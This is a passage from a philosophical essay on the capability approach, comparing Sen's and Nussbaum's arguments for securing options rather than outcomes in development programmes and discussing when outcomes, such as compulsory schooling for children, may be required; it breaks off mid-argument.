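# Capabilities or functionings: what a development programme should aim to secure

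## What functionings and capabilities are

The capability approach is a framework in economics and political philosophy for judging how well people live by what they are able to do and to be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed it from the 1970s onward, partly to counter the habit of measuring development by income. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of basic justice on it, and the United Nations Development Programme uses it to compare countries in its annual Human Development Reports.

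The approach rests on a distinction that comes up as soon as a development programme has to set a target. A programme for girls' schooling can count the girls who are in school or those who could attend if they chose. Suppose a seventeen-year-old has a school she can reach, fees she can pay and parents who would let her go, but she decides against it. The programme has failed with her if its target is attendance, but succeeded if its target is the option to attend.

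### Beings, doings and the freedom to achieve them

A *functioning* is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished, being literate or voting. A *capability* is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Capability Approach*, describe functionings as capabilities that people have realised. A functioning need not be strenuous, and Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, counts lying peacefully in the grass as one.

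Legal permission is not enough for a capability. The older, 2020 revision of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Capability Approach* (2011), gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but can't, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way to get there. Another woman might live next door to the polling station and still lack the capability to vote, because she risks a beating if she goes in. Likewise, a law that admits girls to school doesn't guarantee that any particular girl can attend.

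A *capability set* is all the combinations of functionings that a person could achieve, from which she chooses one. It consists of combinations because a person may be able to achieve each of two functionings but not both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent in a society that offers little support. She could feed her family by taking a job with long hours and a long commute, or she could stay at home and give her children the care they need. She needs to do both, but her capability set doesn't include that combination. A surveyor who recorded her opportunities one at a time would count both and overlook that she can't combine them.

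Sen often uses "capability" in the singular to mean the entire set of feasible combinations of functionings. Nussbaum prefers the plural to stress that health, education, bodily integrity and other capabilities differ in kind and can't all be measured on a single scale.

### Two identical bicycles

Giving people resources may not be enough, because people with the same resources can differ in what they are able to do. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) gives the example of two people who own identical bicycles, one of whom is disabled. Their possessions are equal, and so are the characteristics of those possessions, since each bicycle is a means of transport. But the disabled owner may not be able to get around by bicycle as the other can.

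A *conversion factor* is a personal, social or environmental condition that affects how far a person can turn a resource into a capability. With a bicycle, the disability and never having learned to ride are personal factors, a custom that forbids women to cycle is a social one, and a lack of decent roads is an environmental one. Metabolic rate is also a personal factor, since a person with a high rate needs more food, and therefore more income, to be as well nourished as others. Nussbaum (2003) points out in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that where tradition discourages women from pursuing an education, it usually takes more resources to produce a literate woman than a literate man. A programme that spends equally on boys and girls in such a place therefore does not offer them equal options.

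Other people's wealth can also affect what a person is able to do. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, cites Adam Smith's observation that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on what everyone else wears. Modest clothes that are adequate in a poor society may therefore be humiliating in a rich one.

### Fasting and starving

Sen uses the example of Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India, to show that people with the same functioning can have very different capabilities. Gandhi was as badly nourished as a famine victim, but he could have eaten and the victim could not. No one could have detected that difference by weighing and measuring the two men.

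The example also clears up a confusion about the word "freedom". The political theorist Susan Okin objected that Sen stretches the word too far by treating good health and nourishment as freedoms. Sen replies that he never called being well nourished a freedom; the freedom is being able to be well nourished, whether or not a person uses it. The reply seems right, but it commits Sen to keeping achievement and opportunity apart in practice as well as in theory, which is harder. An investigator who sees that someone is thin still has to find out whether that person could have eaten.

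Sen uses the term *refined functioning* for a functioning described together with the alternatives the person had. "Fasting" is a refined functioning because the word implies that food was available. "Turning down a school place" is also refined, but "not attending school" is not, because it leaves open whether the person had a place. If a programme recorded absences in refined terms, its staff would know a good deal more about its results.

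### What is in the person and what is around her

Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability. *Basic capabilities* are the inborn faculties that make later training possible. *Internal capabilities* are trained or developed abilities, such as literacy, political skill or self-confidence. A *combined capability* is an internal capability together with the outside conditions that let the person use it. Other writers who say "capability" without an adjective generally mean a combined capability.

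Distinguishing internal from combined capabilities helps show what has gone wrong. Many societies educate people well enough to speak their minds on politics but punish them for doing so, which leaves them with the internal capability but not the combined one. Nussbaum finds the opposite failure in some Indian states, which let anyone take part in politics but are terrible at delivering the basic schooling and health care that would enable people to do so. A programme manager would respond to the two situations differently, because more teaching would do little for people whose government silences them.

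Nussbaum admits that the distinction between internal and combined capabilities is not sharp. People usually acquire an internal capability by functioning in some way, and they may lose it if they never get the chance to use it. A child, for example, learns to read by reading. A programme therefore can't always just provide options and leave people to choose, because some options exist only for people who have already practised the activity.

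### Being able to, and choosing for oneself

Sen separates two aspects of freedom with a story about a woman named Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening. Suppose some self-appointed guardians of morals force her to stay at home and polish other people's shoes. She loses the *opportunity aspect* of freedom, which concerns what a person is able to achieve, because she cannot spend the evening as she wants. She also loses the *process aspect*, which concerns whether she makes the choice herself. Now suppose that the guardians instead order her to go out. She ends up doing what she would have done anyway, and the violation is mainly one of process. (Mainly, because a person may count choosing freely among the opportunities she values.)

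Capabilities describe the opportunity aspect, and Sen is clear that they are not sufficient on their own. In his example, women tend to live longer than men when both receive equal care, so an official concerned only with equal capability for a long life could argue for giving men more medical attention than women with the same illnesses. Sen thinks fairness in how people are treated can override that argument. A programme can therefore enlarge people's capability sets in an unacceptable way, and a count of capabilities will not necessarily reveal this.

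### Why income and satisfaction mislead

National statistics, as well as examples like the bicycle, show that income fails as a target because of conversion factors. Sen compared national product per head with life expectancy at birth, using 1984 figures. South Africa had $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years, and China had $310 and 69 years. Averages like these also don't show who gets the money, which matters a great deal if the programme is for girls and the income goes to their fathers.

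Strictly, life expectancy measures an achievement, not a freedom. Sen defends using it by arguing that nearly everybody who has the option of living longer takes it. That is hard to dispute for longevity, but the defence is much weaker for voting or secondary school, where plenty of people decline an option they really have.

Reported satisfaction fails for a different reason. Sen imagines a disabled man who has resigned himself to his condition and takes pleasure in small mercies. He may tell an evaluator that he is quite content, but he still can't move about freely. An *adaptive preference* is one that has adjusted to deprivation or constraint, so that the person no longer wants what she could not have. Nussbaum argues that women's preferences have often adjusted in this way to second-class status, and that a planner who takes satisfaction as the benchmark will therefore favour the status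 quo. When a girl says she never wanted to go to school, an evaluator needs evidence beyond her answer to tell whether she made a considered choice or stopped wanting to go when she learned that school was out of reach.

Satisfaction is a flawed measure of how well people are doing even when nobody has adapted to their circumstances, because some people are easier to please than others. A government that tried to make everyone equally happy might move money from a cheerful woman in a wheelchair to a discontented able-bodied man, which Sen thinks is plainly the wrong way round.

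### Paternalism and perfectionism

Critics of development policy often confuse two complaints, paternalism and perfectionism. *Paternalism* is interfering with a person's liberty to keep her from harming herself or missing a benefit. *Perfectionism* is basing policy on a particular view of what a good life contains.

Paternalism and perfectionism enter a capability theory at different points. Paternalism enters when a government forces an outcome instead of only securing the option. Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, holds that a capability approach prescribes paternalist action to the extent that it requires governments to promote specific functionings instead of the corresponding capabilities, a policy he calls *functionings promotion*. Perfectionism can enter earlier, when somebody decides which capabilities count. Nussbaum points out that somebody has to decide, because governments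 do not owe people every capability, such as being able to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head.

Perfectionism and paternalism can each occur without the other. A ministry that funds music schools because it believes music belongs in a good life, but forces nobody to attend, is perfectionist without being paternalist. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety is paternalist, but legislators need no theory of the good life to pass it beyond the assumption that riders want to survive. *Perfectionism and Paternalism*, a reference entry on how the two are related, defends this separation but allows that some paternalist policies have a perfectionist rationale. Requiring adults to take poetry classes on the ground that poetry improves people would be both perfectionist and paternalist.

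Drawing up a list of capabilities does not make someone a perfectionist. Nussbaum says that people with very different religious and secular views can accept her list for political purposes, each for their own reasons. Other philosophers doubt that she has stayed that neutral.

### Where Sen and Nussbaum part

Sen and Nussbaum agree on nearly all of this vocabulary but use it for different purposes. Sen mainly wants to compare the quality of people's lives by their capabilities rather than their income or contentment. He names capabilities that matter for a given exercise, such as being able to move about, to be educated and to take part in public life, but he will not endorse "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by theorists". He cannot see how anyone would choose the items and their weights without knowing what the list was for, and he thinks the choice should be made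 through public discussion rather than by theory.

Nussbaum argues that a society is minimally just only if its government secures for every citizen a threshold level of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. A government cannot make up for a shortfall in one by supplying more of another. If the state violates someone's religious freedom, she has a claim against it even if she is comfortable and well fed.

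Nussbaum thinks Sen's refusal is a mistake for anyone who wants to talk about justice. She argues that freedoms conflict, as when the freedom of businesses to pollute limits the freedom of citizens to enjoy clean surroundings. When she raised a similar objection with Sen in a public discussion in 2001, he answered that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly. She rejects this answer because she considers some freedoms inherently unjust, such as the freedom to rape one's wife without penalty, and thinks it is absurd to call that freedom good in itself and bad only in use.

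Nussbaum has the stronger argument on that point. No programme can promote freedom in general, and Sen partly concedes this when he singles out health and education. Their remaining disagreement about a list is narrower than it sounds, because Sen objects to a list that nobody may revise, while Nussbaum calls hers open-ended and leaves each nation to work out the details. They still disagree about whether a philosophical argument can settle what governments owe their citizens before the public accepts it. Nussbaum says it can. She argues, for example, that educating girls does not become unjustified because a nation sees no justification for it.

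The difference would affect how an evaluator judged the schooling programme. Someone following Sen would ask whether girls in the district now have better options than before, or than girls elsewhere, and would want residents to have a say in which options count. Someone following Nussbaum would ask how many girls are still below the threshold, even if the average had risen.

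## Why Sen and Nussbaum would secure the option and leave the outcome to the person

Sen and Nussbaum disagree about whether there should be a fixed list of capabilities, but they agree that once a programme has chosen a capability, it should secure it for people and let them decide whether to use it. Nussbaum makes an exception for children. Suppose a programme offers women in a rural district free evening literacy classes with childcare, and a woman who could easily attend stays at home. Sen and Nussbaum would have officials leave her alone rather than withhold her family's food aid until she comes.

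Sen and Nussbaum have three main arguments for securing the option and leaving the outcome to the person: choosing has value of its own, people hold different views of a good life, and people should be agents in their own development. The first is the most famous, but it applies less strongly to the woman at home than it first seems to.

### Losing every option but one

Sen made the argument about choosing in his 1987 Alfred Marshall Lecture, and he began with how economists usually value options. A consumer's *budget set* is every bundle of goods she can afford, given her income and the prices. Standard theory judges the set by the bundle she picks from it. If all the other bundles disappeared, she would still buy the same things, so economists would call her exactly as well off as before. Sen thinks they would be overlooking a loss. In steps, his argument is:

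1. If options mattered only as a means to what people end up with, a person would lose nothing when all her options disappeared except the one she would have picked.
2. She does lose something, because choosing is a valuable part of a human life.
3. So her options have a value beyond the value of what she picks, and anyone who judges how well she is doing has to take them into account.

Let *S* be the set of options a person has, *x* the one she picks, and *V* the value to her of having a given set. Someone who values options only as a means holds that *V*(*S*) = *V*({*x*}), where {*x*} is the set containing only *x*. Sen holds that *V*(*S*) can be greater than *V*({*x*}).

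The argument depends on whether she loses something. Sen cites Aristotle, who thought that the ability to choose sets human beings apart from other animals, but Sen's own examples are more persuasive. A man who is fasting prefers fasting to eating normally, though he may have no wish to go hungry when there is no food to refuse. If the food disappears, he still eats nothing, but he can no longer fast, which is what he wanted to do.

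Sen's other example is about newspapers. He might choose to read *The Times* rather than any other paper or none. But if the government banned every other paper, he might read a banned one instead, or nothing if he couldn't get one. This breaks Property α, a rule that economists often treat as part of rationality. Under this rule, someone who picks *x* from a set will pick *x* again from any smaller set drawn from it that still contains *x*. Yet Sen's newspaper reader doesn't seem at all irrational.

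An opponent could answer that the reader objects to the government and doesn't mind having fewer papers to choose from. If the other papers had gone bankrupt, he would probably have kept buying *The Times*. The fasting example avoids this problem, since a bad harvest would spoil the fast just as a decree would. But fasting is unusual because its point depends on food being available. Most activities don't depend on an alternative in this way, and a woman who enjoys swimming may not care if the tennis courts close.

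Sen's partial defence is that people treat three separate questions as one: how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom adds to her well-being, and how much it should count when we judge a society. The swimmer has less freedom after the courts close, even if she is no worse off. That seems right, but it also means that the examples don't establish how much options are worth, which matters a great deal for policy.

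Sen writes *x/S* for choosing *x* from the set *S*. Let *a* be attending the literacy class and *h* staying at home. Sen's argument supports the claim that *a*/{*a*, *h*} is better than *a*/{*a*}, meaning that attending freely is better than attending because there is no alternative. But the official has to choose between *h*/{*a*, *h*}, which results if he leaves the woman alone, and *a*/{*a*}, which results if he compels her. If he compels her, she gains literacy but loses the freedom to stay at home. Someone could accept everything Sen said in the lecture, think that literacy is worth far more than a free evening, and compel her.

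So the argument about choosing gives a programme a reason to count options, but not to stop at them. Sen and Nussbaum need another argument for why the official shouldn't compel her.

### People who hold different views of a good life

Nussbaum supplies it with an argument about respect:

1. Citizens hold different religious and secular views of how to live, and their government owes all of them respect.
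2. A government that requires a functioning forces some citizens to act against their own view of how to live. If it secures the capability instead, they can decline to use it.
3. So a government that respects its citizens will secure capabilities and leave the functionings to them.

Nussbaum's best example is voting. The Amish, a Christian community in the United States, believe it is wrong for them to take part in political life, but they support the right of citizens to vote. Nussbaum points out that compulsory voting would violate their convictions, while a right to vote does not. Similarly, people who would be outraged by an established church can support freedom of religion.

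Nussbaum applies the same reasoning to health. She writes that there is "a huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting health capabilities, because only a government that promotes the capabilities honours people's choices about how to live. A clinic that anyone can visit is compatible with nearly every view of life, whereas compulsory treatment conflicts with the views of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood.

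This argument settles some cases that Sen's lecture leaves open. If the woman stays away from the literacy class because of a religious conviction, compelling her to attend is wrong even if she would gain a lot from learning to read. We no longer have to weigh the value of literacy against the value of a free evening.

But many people decline things for reasons unrelated to their view of a good life. An Amish farmer refuses to vote because he thinks voting is wrong, while a man who smokes thirty cigarettes a day may have no such conviction about health and may wish he could stop. Nussbaum's phrase "lifestyle choices" covers both men, though only the farmer has a conviction for the government to respect. So the argument is strongest for voting and religion, and much weaker for diet, exercise and check-ups. To defend leaving the smoker to choose, Nussbaum has to appeal to the value of choosing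 or to a general objection to paternalism.

Targeting capabilities reduces disagreement without removing it, because some people object to the capability itself. Some men object to women learning to read, for example, even when the classes are voluntary. Nussbaum doesn't try to accommodate them, and I doubt many readers would want her to.

### People as agents

The argument about agency begins from a different complaint, which is that development workers can treat people as patients:

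1. People have aims of their own, and these include aims for their families and communities as well as for themselves.
2. A programme that fixes the outcome, whatever the people in it decide, treats them only as recipients of benefits.
3. Treating adults who can run their own lives in this way fails to respect them.
4. So a programme should give people the means to act and let them decide what to do.

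Nussbaum thinks leaving the choice to the person matters especially for women, because societies have often treated them as passive dependents. She also argues that people who make satisfaction the goal of development treat it as a state to end up in and overlook the part people play in reaching it. She favours reserving a third of the seats on India's village councils for women, which gives women a share in local decisions without requiring any particular woman to stand for office.

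Agency may also produce better results, and Sen's lecture offers some evidence from the history of famine. India had no famine between independence in 1947 and the lecture forty years later. Yet in 1983 it had 2,115 calories a day per person, slightly fewer than Sudan or Ethiopia, which had both recently suffered famines. Sen credits early government relief, often through public jobs that paid cash wages, so that people could buy their own food. He also credits newspapers and opposition parties, which made it hard for any Indian government to ignore starvation. China's controlled press put no such pressure on its government during the famine of 1958–61, which killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people.

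In ordinary years, China's public distribution of food and health care helped to keep its death rate well below India's. At China's death rate, India would have had about 3.3 million fewer deaths in 1981. Nine years of excess deaths at that level would exceed even the higher estimate of China's famine deaths. Newspapers and opposition parties helped India to avoid famine, but they put little effective pressure on its governments to end chronic hunger.

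This is mixed evidence for agency. It is also not clear that the hungry themselves were the agents, since journalists and politicians did most of what Sen describes. Sen and Nussbaum have a stronger case when they defend agency as a matter of respect, whatever its results.

Anyone who takes that defence seriously will probably want people to have more than good options. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a benevolent ruler who uses his wealth to improve his country's schools and hospitals. People can use them only for as long as he allows it, so Pettit concludes that they lack the capabilities for health and education. The political philosopher Jessica Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, goes further and supposes that the ruler hands the hospitals over to an independent body and gives up all influence on it. Nobody can now take the hospitals away on a whim, but Begon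 thinks that the people still lack an important freedom, because they had no say in whether to set up the system. The same objection could apply to services that foreign donors set up without giving the people who use them a say.

### Could achievements carry the value of choice?

Sen's notation seems to weaken his case for making capabilities a separate target. If a programme recorded everyone's achievements as refined functionings, in the form *x/S* (*x* chosen from the set of options *S*), the record would already include the value of choice.

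Sen describes two ways to include freedom in an account of how someone lives. We can count choosing as another functioning, alongside being healthy or literate, or we can describe each functioning in a way that includes the alternatives the person rejected. He thinks these differ mostly in form, and that the important thing is to include freedom somehow.

Defenders of capabilities often say they are preferable to functionings because they take account of freedom and contain at least as much information. In *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey disputes the claim about information. He argues that if we care about freedom and full information, we should look at refined functionings and not at capabilities alone.

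A capability set does not record which option a person chose. Suppose that 100 women in each of two villages could attend a literacy class, and that 80 attend in one village and 5 in the other. If the women all have the same options, a list of their capability sets will be identical for the two villages, and it won't show that one is about to have many more readers than the other. The pair *x/S* does show this, because it includes the chosen option *x* as well as the set *S*.

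Fleurbaey seems to me clearly right about what an evaluator should record.

Whether a programme should aim at a woman's choice together with the options she had is a separate question, because a target gives staff a reason to act. If the programme earns more credit when a woman who is free to attend or not chooses to attend, its staff will want women to attend and may pressure those who don't. As long as the women remain formally free to refuse, that pressure may never appear in a description of their options.

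Sen and Nussbaum can therefore keep capabilities as the target and use attendance as information. This position is reasonable, but they have to explain why achievements should matter to an evaluator and not to the people who run the programme. Fleurbaey holds that achievements, as well as opportunities, may matter when we evaluate a society. An official who agrees with him will find it odd to measure something important without trying to increase it.

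### Malaria and other things that nobody chooses

The philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed with Sen that we should look at what goods do for people, rather than at their resources or their satisfaction, but he thought "capability" was the wrong name for this. Goods do many things for people who exercise no capability. A baby gets nourishment from milk, which is more than pleasure, without deciding anything. An adult may get nourishment from a drip, or good health from living in a place without malaria.

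Cohen called everything that goods do for people *midfare*. It includes the capabilities that goods give people, the functionings people achieve by their own activity, and the benefits they receive without doing anything. He counted freedom as an important part of midfare, but he objected that Sen's account of well-being was too "athletic", as though a benefit counted only if the person had actively obtained it.

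If a development programme should aim only at capabilities, it is not obvious why it should drain swamps to eradicate malaria. When a government eradicates malaria from a district, the people who live there don't choose to be free of it. They even lose an option, since they can no longer catch the disease.

Sen replied that he never intended the athleticism. Active choice is one part of living freely, but a person can also be freer because things have turned out as she would have chosen. On this view, eradicating malaria makes people freer because they would choose to live without it. Similarly, Sen thinks a disabled woman who can go out whenever she likes has the same capability whether she relies on kind volunteers or on servants who have to obey her.

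Begon rightly finds this reply unsatisfactory. It is strange to say that someone has become freer because something she likes has happened, when she had nothing to do with it. Sen also takes the disabled woman's situation too lightly. Unlike a woman with obedient servants, she has to stay on good terms with the volunteers, and they may still lose interest.

Begon responds by separating what makes a person's life go well from what a government should aim to provide, two questions that Cohen treats together. She accepts that freedom from malaria is good for people who did nothing to bring it about and, against Sen, that it isn't a capability. A government can still pursue it as a means to the capability for good health, because nobody has that capability securely in a district where malaria is widespread.

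In her view, a government should provide people with control. A person has control over an outcome when three conditions hold. First, they decide voluntarily, without coercion and with the relevant facts. Second, their decision settles the matter whichever way they choose, so someone with control over their nourishment can eat or fast. Third, their control doesn't depend on anyone's permission.

Nobody can have that sort of control over a swamp, because a villager who decided whether to drain it would be deciding for all her neighbours. Begon therefore proposes that the people affected should decide together, with equal votes, and that each person should then choose how to use the result. For example, a community votes on whether to have a public health service, and its members choose whether to go to the doctor.

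Begon limits what the majority can do. The people who decide must be the people affected, they should decide only what necessarily affects them all, and individuals should keep control over the central parts of their lives. She compares two vaccines against a serious but rarely fatal disease, both of which work only if most people take them. A community may vote to make the vaccine compulsory if it has no side effects, but probably may not if it leaves half of those who take it infertile, because that would take away many people's control over whether to have children.

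The vote is the weak point, because a villager with one vote in ten thousand has very little control over what happens to the swamp. Begon answers that the vote is meant to show people respect, not to get each of them what she wants. Losing a vote is not an insult, but a government that never asks insults even the people who would have agreed with it. This is a plausible defence of fair procedure, but it has little to do with what any single villager can do or be, which is what capabilities were supposed to describe.

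Cohen is therefore partly right. Some of the most valuable things a programme can deliver are outcomes, and it is better to admit this than to stretch the word "freedom" to cover them. But his examples don't help the official with the literacy class, because people don't have to do anything when a government drains a swamp, while the woman at home would have to give up her evenings. Begon also notes that people can sometimes avoid malaria by choice, if they have bed nets and drugs. A government that hands out nets gives people an option, but still has to decide whether to make them use it.

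### Whether a list takes sides

Other critics, including the political theorist Eric Nelson, doubt that capabilities accommodate different ways of life as well as Nussbaum believes. They argue that any list of capabilities favours some lives over others. A programme that pays for clinics and literacy classes but not pilgrimages does more for people who want health and learning than for people who care most about visiting a shrine.

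The objection has extra force because Sen wanted to improve on the theory of John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls proposed to judge people's shares by *primary goods*, things that a rational person wants whatever else she wants, including basic liberties, free choice of occupation, income and wealth. He could say that he took no view of what people should do with them. Sen's example of the two bicycles counts against primary goods too, but to notice that the disabled owner is worse off, one has to decide that getting around matters. A government that moves from Rawls's goods to Sen's capabilities gains useful information but gives up some of its neutrality.

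Ian Carter makes a related point about paternalism. A government that offers people only the capabilities for functionings it considers valuable leaves them free only where it approves of what they might do. If it tries to avoid this by promoting capability in general, Carter thinks it will end up either giving people what they most want or giving them resources to use as they wish, both of which Sen had rejected.

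Begon tries to find a middle position. A government can name a domain, such as health, without naming a favoured result within it. People would then have control over their health, including the freedom to neglect it, but they would not have a claim to everything they might like, such as a Stradivarius. This improves on a list of approved functionings, but somebody still has to decide which domains to include, and people who value something left out might reasonably object.

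Nussbaum doesn't think complete neutrality is possible or desirable. She argues that people who say they respect different views of life must be willing to protect freedom of religion, speech and association everywhere, which is itself a commitment. The details can still differ between countries, since a right to free speech that suits Germany might be too restrictive in the United States. Her reply works well for the liberties but less well for play or living in relation to nature, because a government could respect every religion without funding any parks.

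Nelson's objection succeeds against anyone who claims that a list of capabilities is neutral. It doesn't give governments a reason to require functionings, since that would favour some ways of living much more heavily than offering capabilities does. A woman with no interest in reading may pay a little tax towards a class that she never attends, but compulsory attendance would take up her evenings.

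Some new options, however, affect even people who don't want them. Begon gives the example of industrial development that brings badly needed jobs to an area but destroys the landscape. People who wanted to live close to nature can't keep that way of life by turning down the jobs. A programme that adds options for some residents should check whether it is removing options for others.

### Options that nobody uses

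The philosopher Richard Arneson disagrees with Sen and Nussbaum at a more basic level, because he holds that options matter only for the good lives they lead to. Nussbaum reports that, on health, he concludes that governments should use their power to make people live more healthily. She and Sen reject this because they value choice so highly.

Someone who shares Arneson's premise could still favour leaving people alone most of the time. Serena Olsaretti, who defends Sen against Cohen, argues that a functioning improves a person's life only if she endorses it, and that people are most likely to endorse what they were free to refuse. If Olsaretti is right, forcing the woman to attend the literacy class may defeat the purpose of the class.

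Begon objects that this defence of choice is fragile. Olsaretti counts a person as endorsing a functioning as long as nobody forces it on her, so someone who has undergone hypnosis could count. An official who could reliably make people want the right things would then have no further reason to let them choose.

If that hypothetical official knew that the woman would be better off in the class, and could make her want to go without upsetting her, Arneson's premise would give him a reason to do so. Sen and Nussbaum would still object. This is the real disagreement, and it is hard to see how either side could persuade the other. Begon openly declines to try. Real officials seldom know this much, which is a reason for restraint that Arneson could also accept.

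Nussbaum concedes that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people never used them and slept all through life. In that limited way, she allows, functioning is the end-point of capability, but she maintains in the same passage that capabilities have value in themselves.

The two statements are compatible only if Nussbaum gives up the idea that capabilities are valuable whatever people do. The sleepers have excellent options but have never chosen anything, including sleep. An Amish farmer who never votes differs from them because he has considered voting and turned it down. If this is the difference that matters, at least part of the value of capabilities depends on people actually making choices. Sen also suggests that choosing may itself be an important functioning. Nussbaum therefore can't say that functionings are irrelevant to whether a society is good, because her view requires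 people to have at least one of them, choosing.

The concession weakens Nussbaum's position more when money is short. Suppose that the literacy class runs for ten years and no woman ever comes, although all of them could. Nussbaum can still say that it would be wrong to force them, but she will find it much harder to defend keeping the class open when the same money would pay for a clinic that the women want. Arneson's premise supports both coercing people and closing services that they don't use, and Nussbaum can accept the second while rejecting the first. But she would then need to know how many women attend the class, even though her target is how many could.

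A women's refuge may protect wives who never go there, if their husbands know that they could leave. Low attendance alone therefore wouldn't show that the refuge had failed.

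## When the outcome may be required: children and compulsory schooling

Sen and Nussbaum would let a woman decide whether to attend an evening literacy class, but they would not let her seven-year-old daughter decide whether to go to school. Nearly everyone who favours capabilities for adults makes the same exception for children. In one sentence of *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum calls compulsory education defensible as a necessary prelude to adult capability.

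The exception for children is easy to accept, but its limits are hard to set. Anyone running a schools programme has to know which functionings it may require, up to what age, and whether it may overrule parents as well as children. The answers depend on what makes children different from adults.

### Immaturity and practice

Nussbaum gives two grounds for requiring functionings of children. *A Philosophical Examination of Social Justice and Child Poverty* (Schweiger and Graf, 2015) quotes the relevant passages from her earlier books at length. The first ground is that children are cognitively immature. In Schweiger and Graf's example, a baby can't know that a painful vaccination will protect her from a severe illness. The second is that people often have to exercise a function in childhood to have the capability as adults. For example, a girl who has spent ten years away from books won't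 be able to read just because she turns eighteen.

Immaturity and the need for practice justify different requirements. A child's immaturity can justify many requirements that teach the child nothing. Nussbaum supports compulsory health care and an age of consent for sex, so that the law protects children's bodies "whether they like it or not". The need for practice can't justify these, because a vaccination isn't practice for anything and an age of consent forbids an activity. It does justify requiring children to read and do arithmetic, however sensible they are. A bright eleven-year-old may understand exactly what she would lose by giving up arithmetic, but she still has to practise long division to learn it.

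Immaturity and the need for practice also end at different times. Immaturity ends when a person can weigh a given decision, which happens sooner for a haircut than for surgery. The need for practice ends when she has the ability, or when more lessons would add little to it. A girl may read fluently at nine, long before anyone would let her refuse an operation, while her mother may reach forty without having learned to read.

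The need for practice can't justify compulsion by itself. The mother needs lessons as much as her daughter does, but an official may not force her into the literacy class, because she is an adult who can judge for herself. The case for compulsory schooling therefore depends on both the child's need for practice, which opening a school doesn't ensure, and her immaturity, which is why her refusal isn't decisive.

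Even if children are too immature to decide for themselves, it is still an open question who should decide for them. Parents can usually judge better than a small child, but so can a government ministry. Nussbaum gives the state a role on behalf of the adults that children will become. She thinks it has a strong interest in any treatment of children that has a lasting effect on their capabilities as adults. Dixon and Nussbaum (2012), in *Children's Rights and a Capabilities Approach*, accept that governments may limit parents' freedoms to protect those future capabilities.

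Some parents keep a child at home out of need rather than conviction. Nussbaum mentions poor families in the Indian state of Gujarat who may feel they can't survive without a child's wages. A fine would only make such a family poorer, which is one reason some programmes pay cash to families whose children attend.

### The passenger and the pilot

Sen approaches children differently, through the idea of a right. In *Children and Human Rights*, a lecture he gave in New Delhi, Sen (2006) complained that more than 40 per cent of Indian children still lacked full protection from avoidable diseases. He wanted to call this a violation of their human rights, which he understands as claims to important freedoms. One objection is that if people use a freedom by making decisions, and small children don't make considered decisions, it is hard to see how they could have such rights.

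Sen answers that a person can have a freedom without controlling how it comes about. An airline passenger values her freedom to fly safely, but she wouldn't increase it by seizing the controls. A person's freedom from other people's cigarette smoke depends partly on the smokers and on whoever can restrain them.

Sen then applies his distinction between the process and opportunity aspects of freedom. The process aspect, making the choice oneself, is "not particularly relevant" to children's rights except in minimal ways, such as a child's freedom to get attention by screaming. The opportunity aspect, what children are able to do and be now and later, applies fully. These opportunities depend on public policy and on a great many agencies, and Sen thinks all of these agencies have obligations to children.

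The example does show that someone can be free without being in control. But the passenger chose to fly and picked the destination, and a child has made no such choice. Sen fills the gap by appealing to what children "can be reasonably expected to want". That is enough for a measles vaccine, but it helps much less with a fifteen-year-old whose father expects her to want a life on the farm and whose teacher expects her to want a diploma. The lecture also treats children as a single group, though what Sen says about the process aspect is far more plausible for a baby than for a teenager.

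Begon's complaint that Sen stretches the word "freedom" to cover good outcomes also applies here. The complaint matters less with toddlers, because nobody could give them the kind of control Begon wants governments to provide for adults.

### Functionings first, capabilities later

The philosopher Colin Macleod objects that the capability approach assumes people who can make autonomous decisions, and so has trouble including young children. Schweiger and Graf respond that society owes children achieved functionings rather than capabilities, up to a threshold in every important area of life. As children grow up and become able to use options, society gradually comes to owe them capabilities instead.

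Part of the case for requiring outcomes for children is that options do little for the very young. A toddler is no freer for having a wide choice of valuable activities, and too many decisions may overburden her. If parents and government let children leave school at seven, live on junk food and skip the dentist, those children would probably have serious accusations to make as adults.

Schweiger and Graf add that children need functionings to have a good childhood, whatever happens afterwards. This fills a gap in Nussbaum's two grounds. A six-year-old with an illness that will kill her before she is ten will never have adult capabilities, so the need for practice gives no reason to look after her well. Her immaturity explains why her parents may overrule her when she refuses dinner, but the dinner matters because she is hungry now. The importance of a good childhood also counts against a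 school that prepares children for adult life by making them miserable for ten years.

Schweiger and Graf use two ideas from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit to decide which functionings should take priority. A *fertile functioning* improves other parts of a person's life, as good health usually does. A *corrosive disadvantage* damages other parts, as physical abuse in childhood can damage a person's health, income and peace of mind decades later. Finding out which functionings are fertile takes empirical research, and the results may vary from place to place.

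Dixon and Nussbaum use these ideas to argue that children may come before adults where the children are especially vulnerable, or where protecting them costs far less than protecting adults. A district that could afford either a primary school or the mothers' literacy class, but not both, might choose the school for these reasons. Dixon and Nussbaum would still count it as a failure of justice if the mothers stayed below the threshold, and they would expect the district to look for a way to bring them above it.

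Under Schweiger and Graf's theory, a programme should shift its aim from functionings to capabilities as children grow up, but the theory doesn't specify how quickly or at what age. Schweiger and Graf point out that a two-year-old and a twelve-year-old differ far more in their abilities than a twenty-five-year-old and a fifty-five-year-old do, and that it is humiliating for an adolescent when adults treat her like a toddler. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about teenagers who are nearly as competent as most adults.

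### Teaching children that they may choose

Suppose that a school keeps a girl healthy and teaches her to read, but she leaves it convinced that other people should make the decisions in her life. Ferracioli and Terlazzo (2014), in *Educating for Autonomy*, argue that she would lack many of the capabilities that the school was supposed to give her. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

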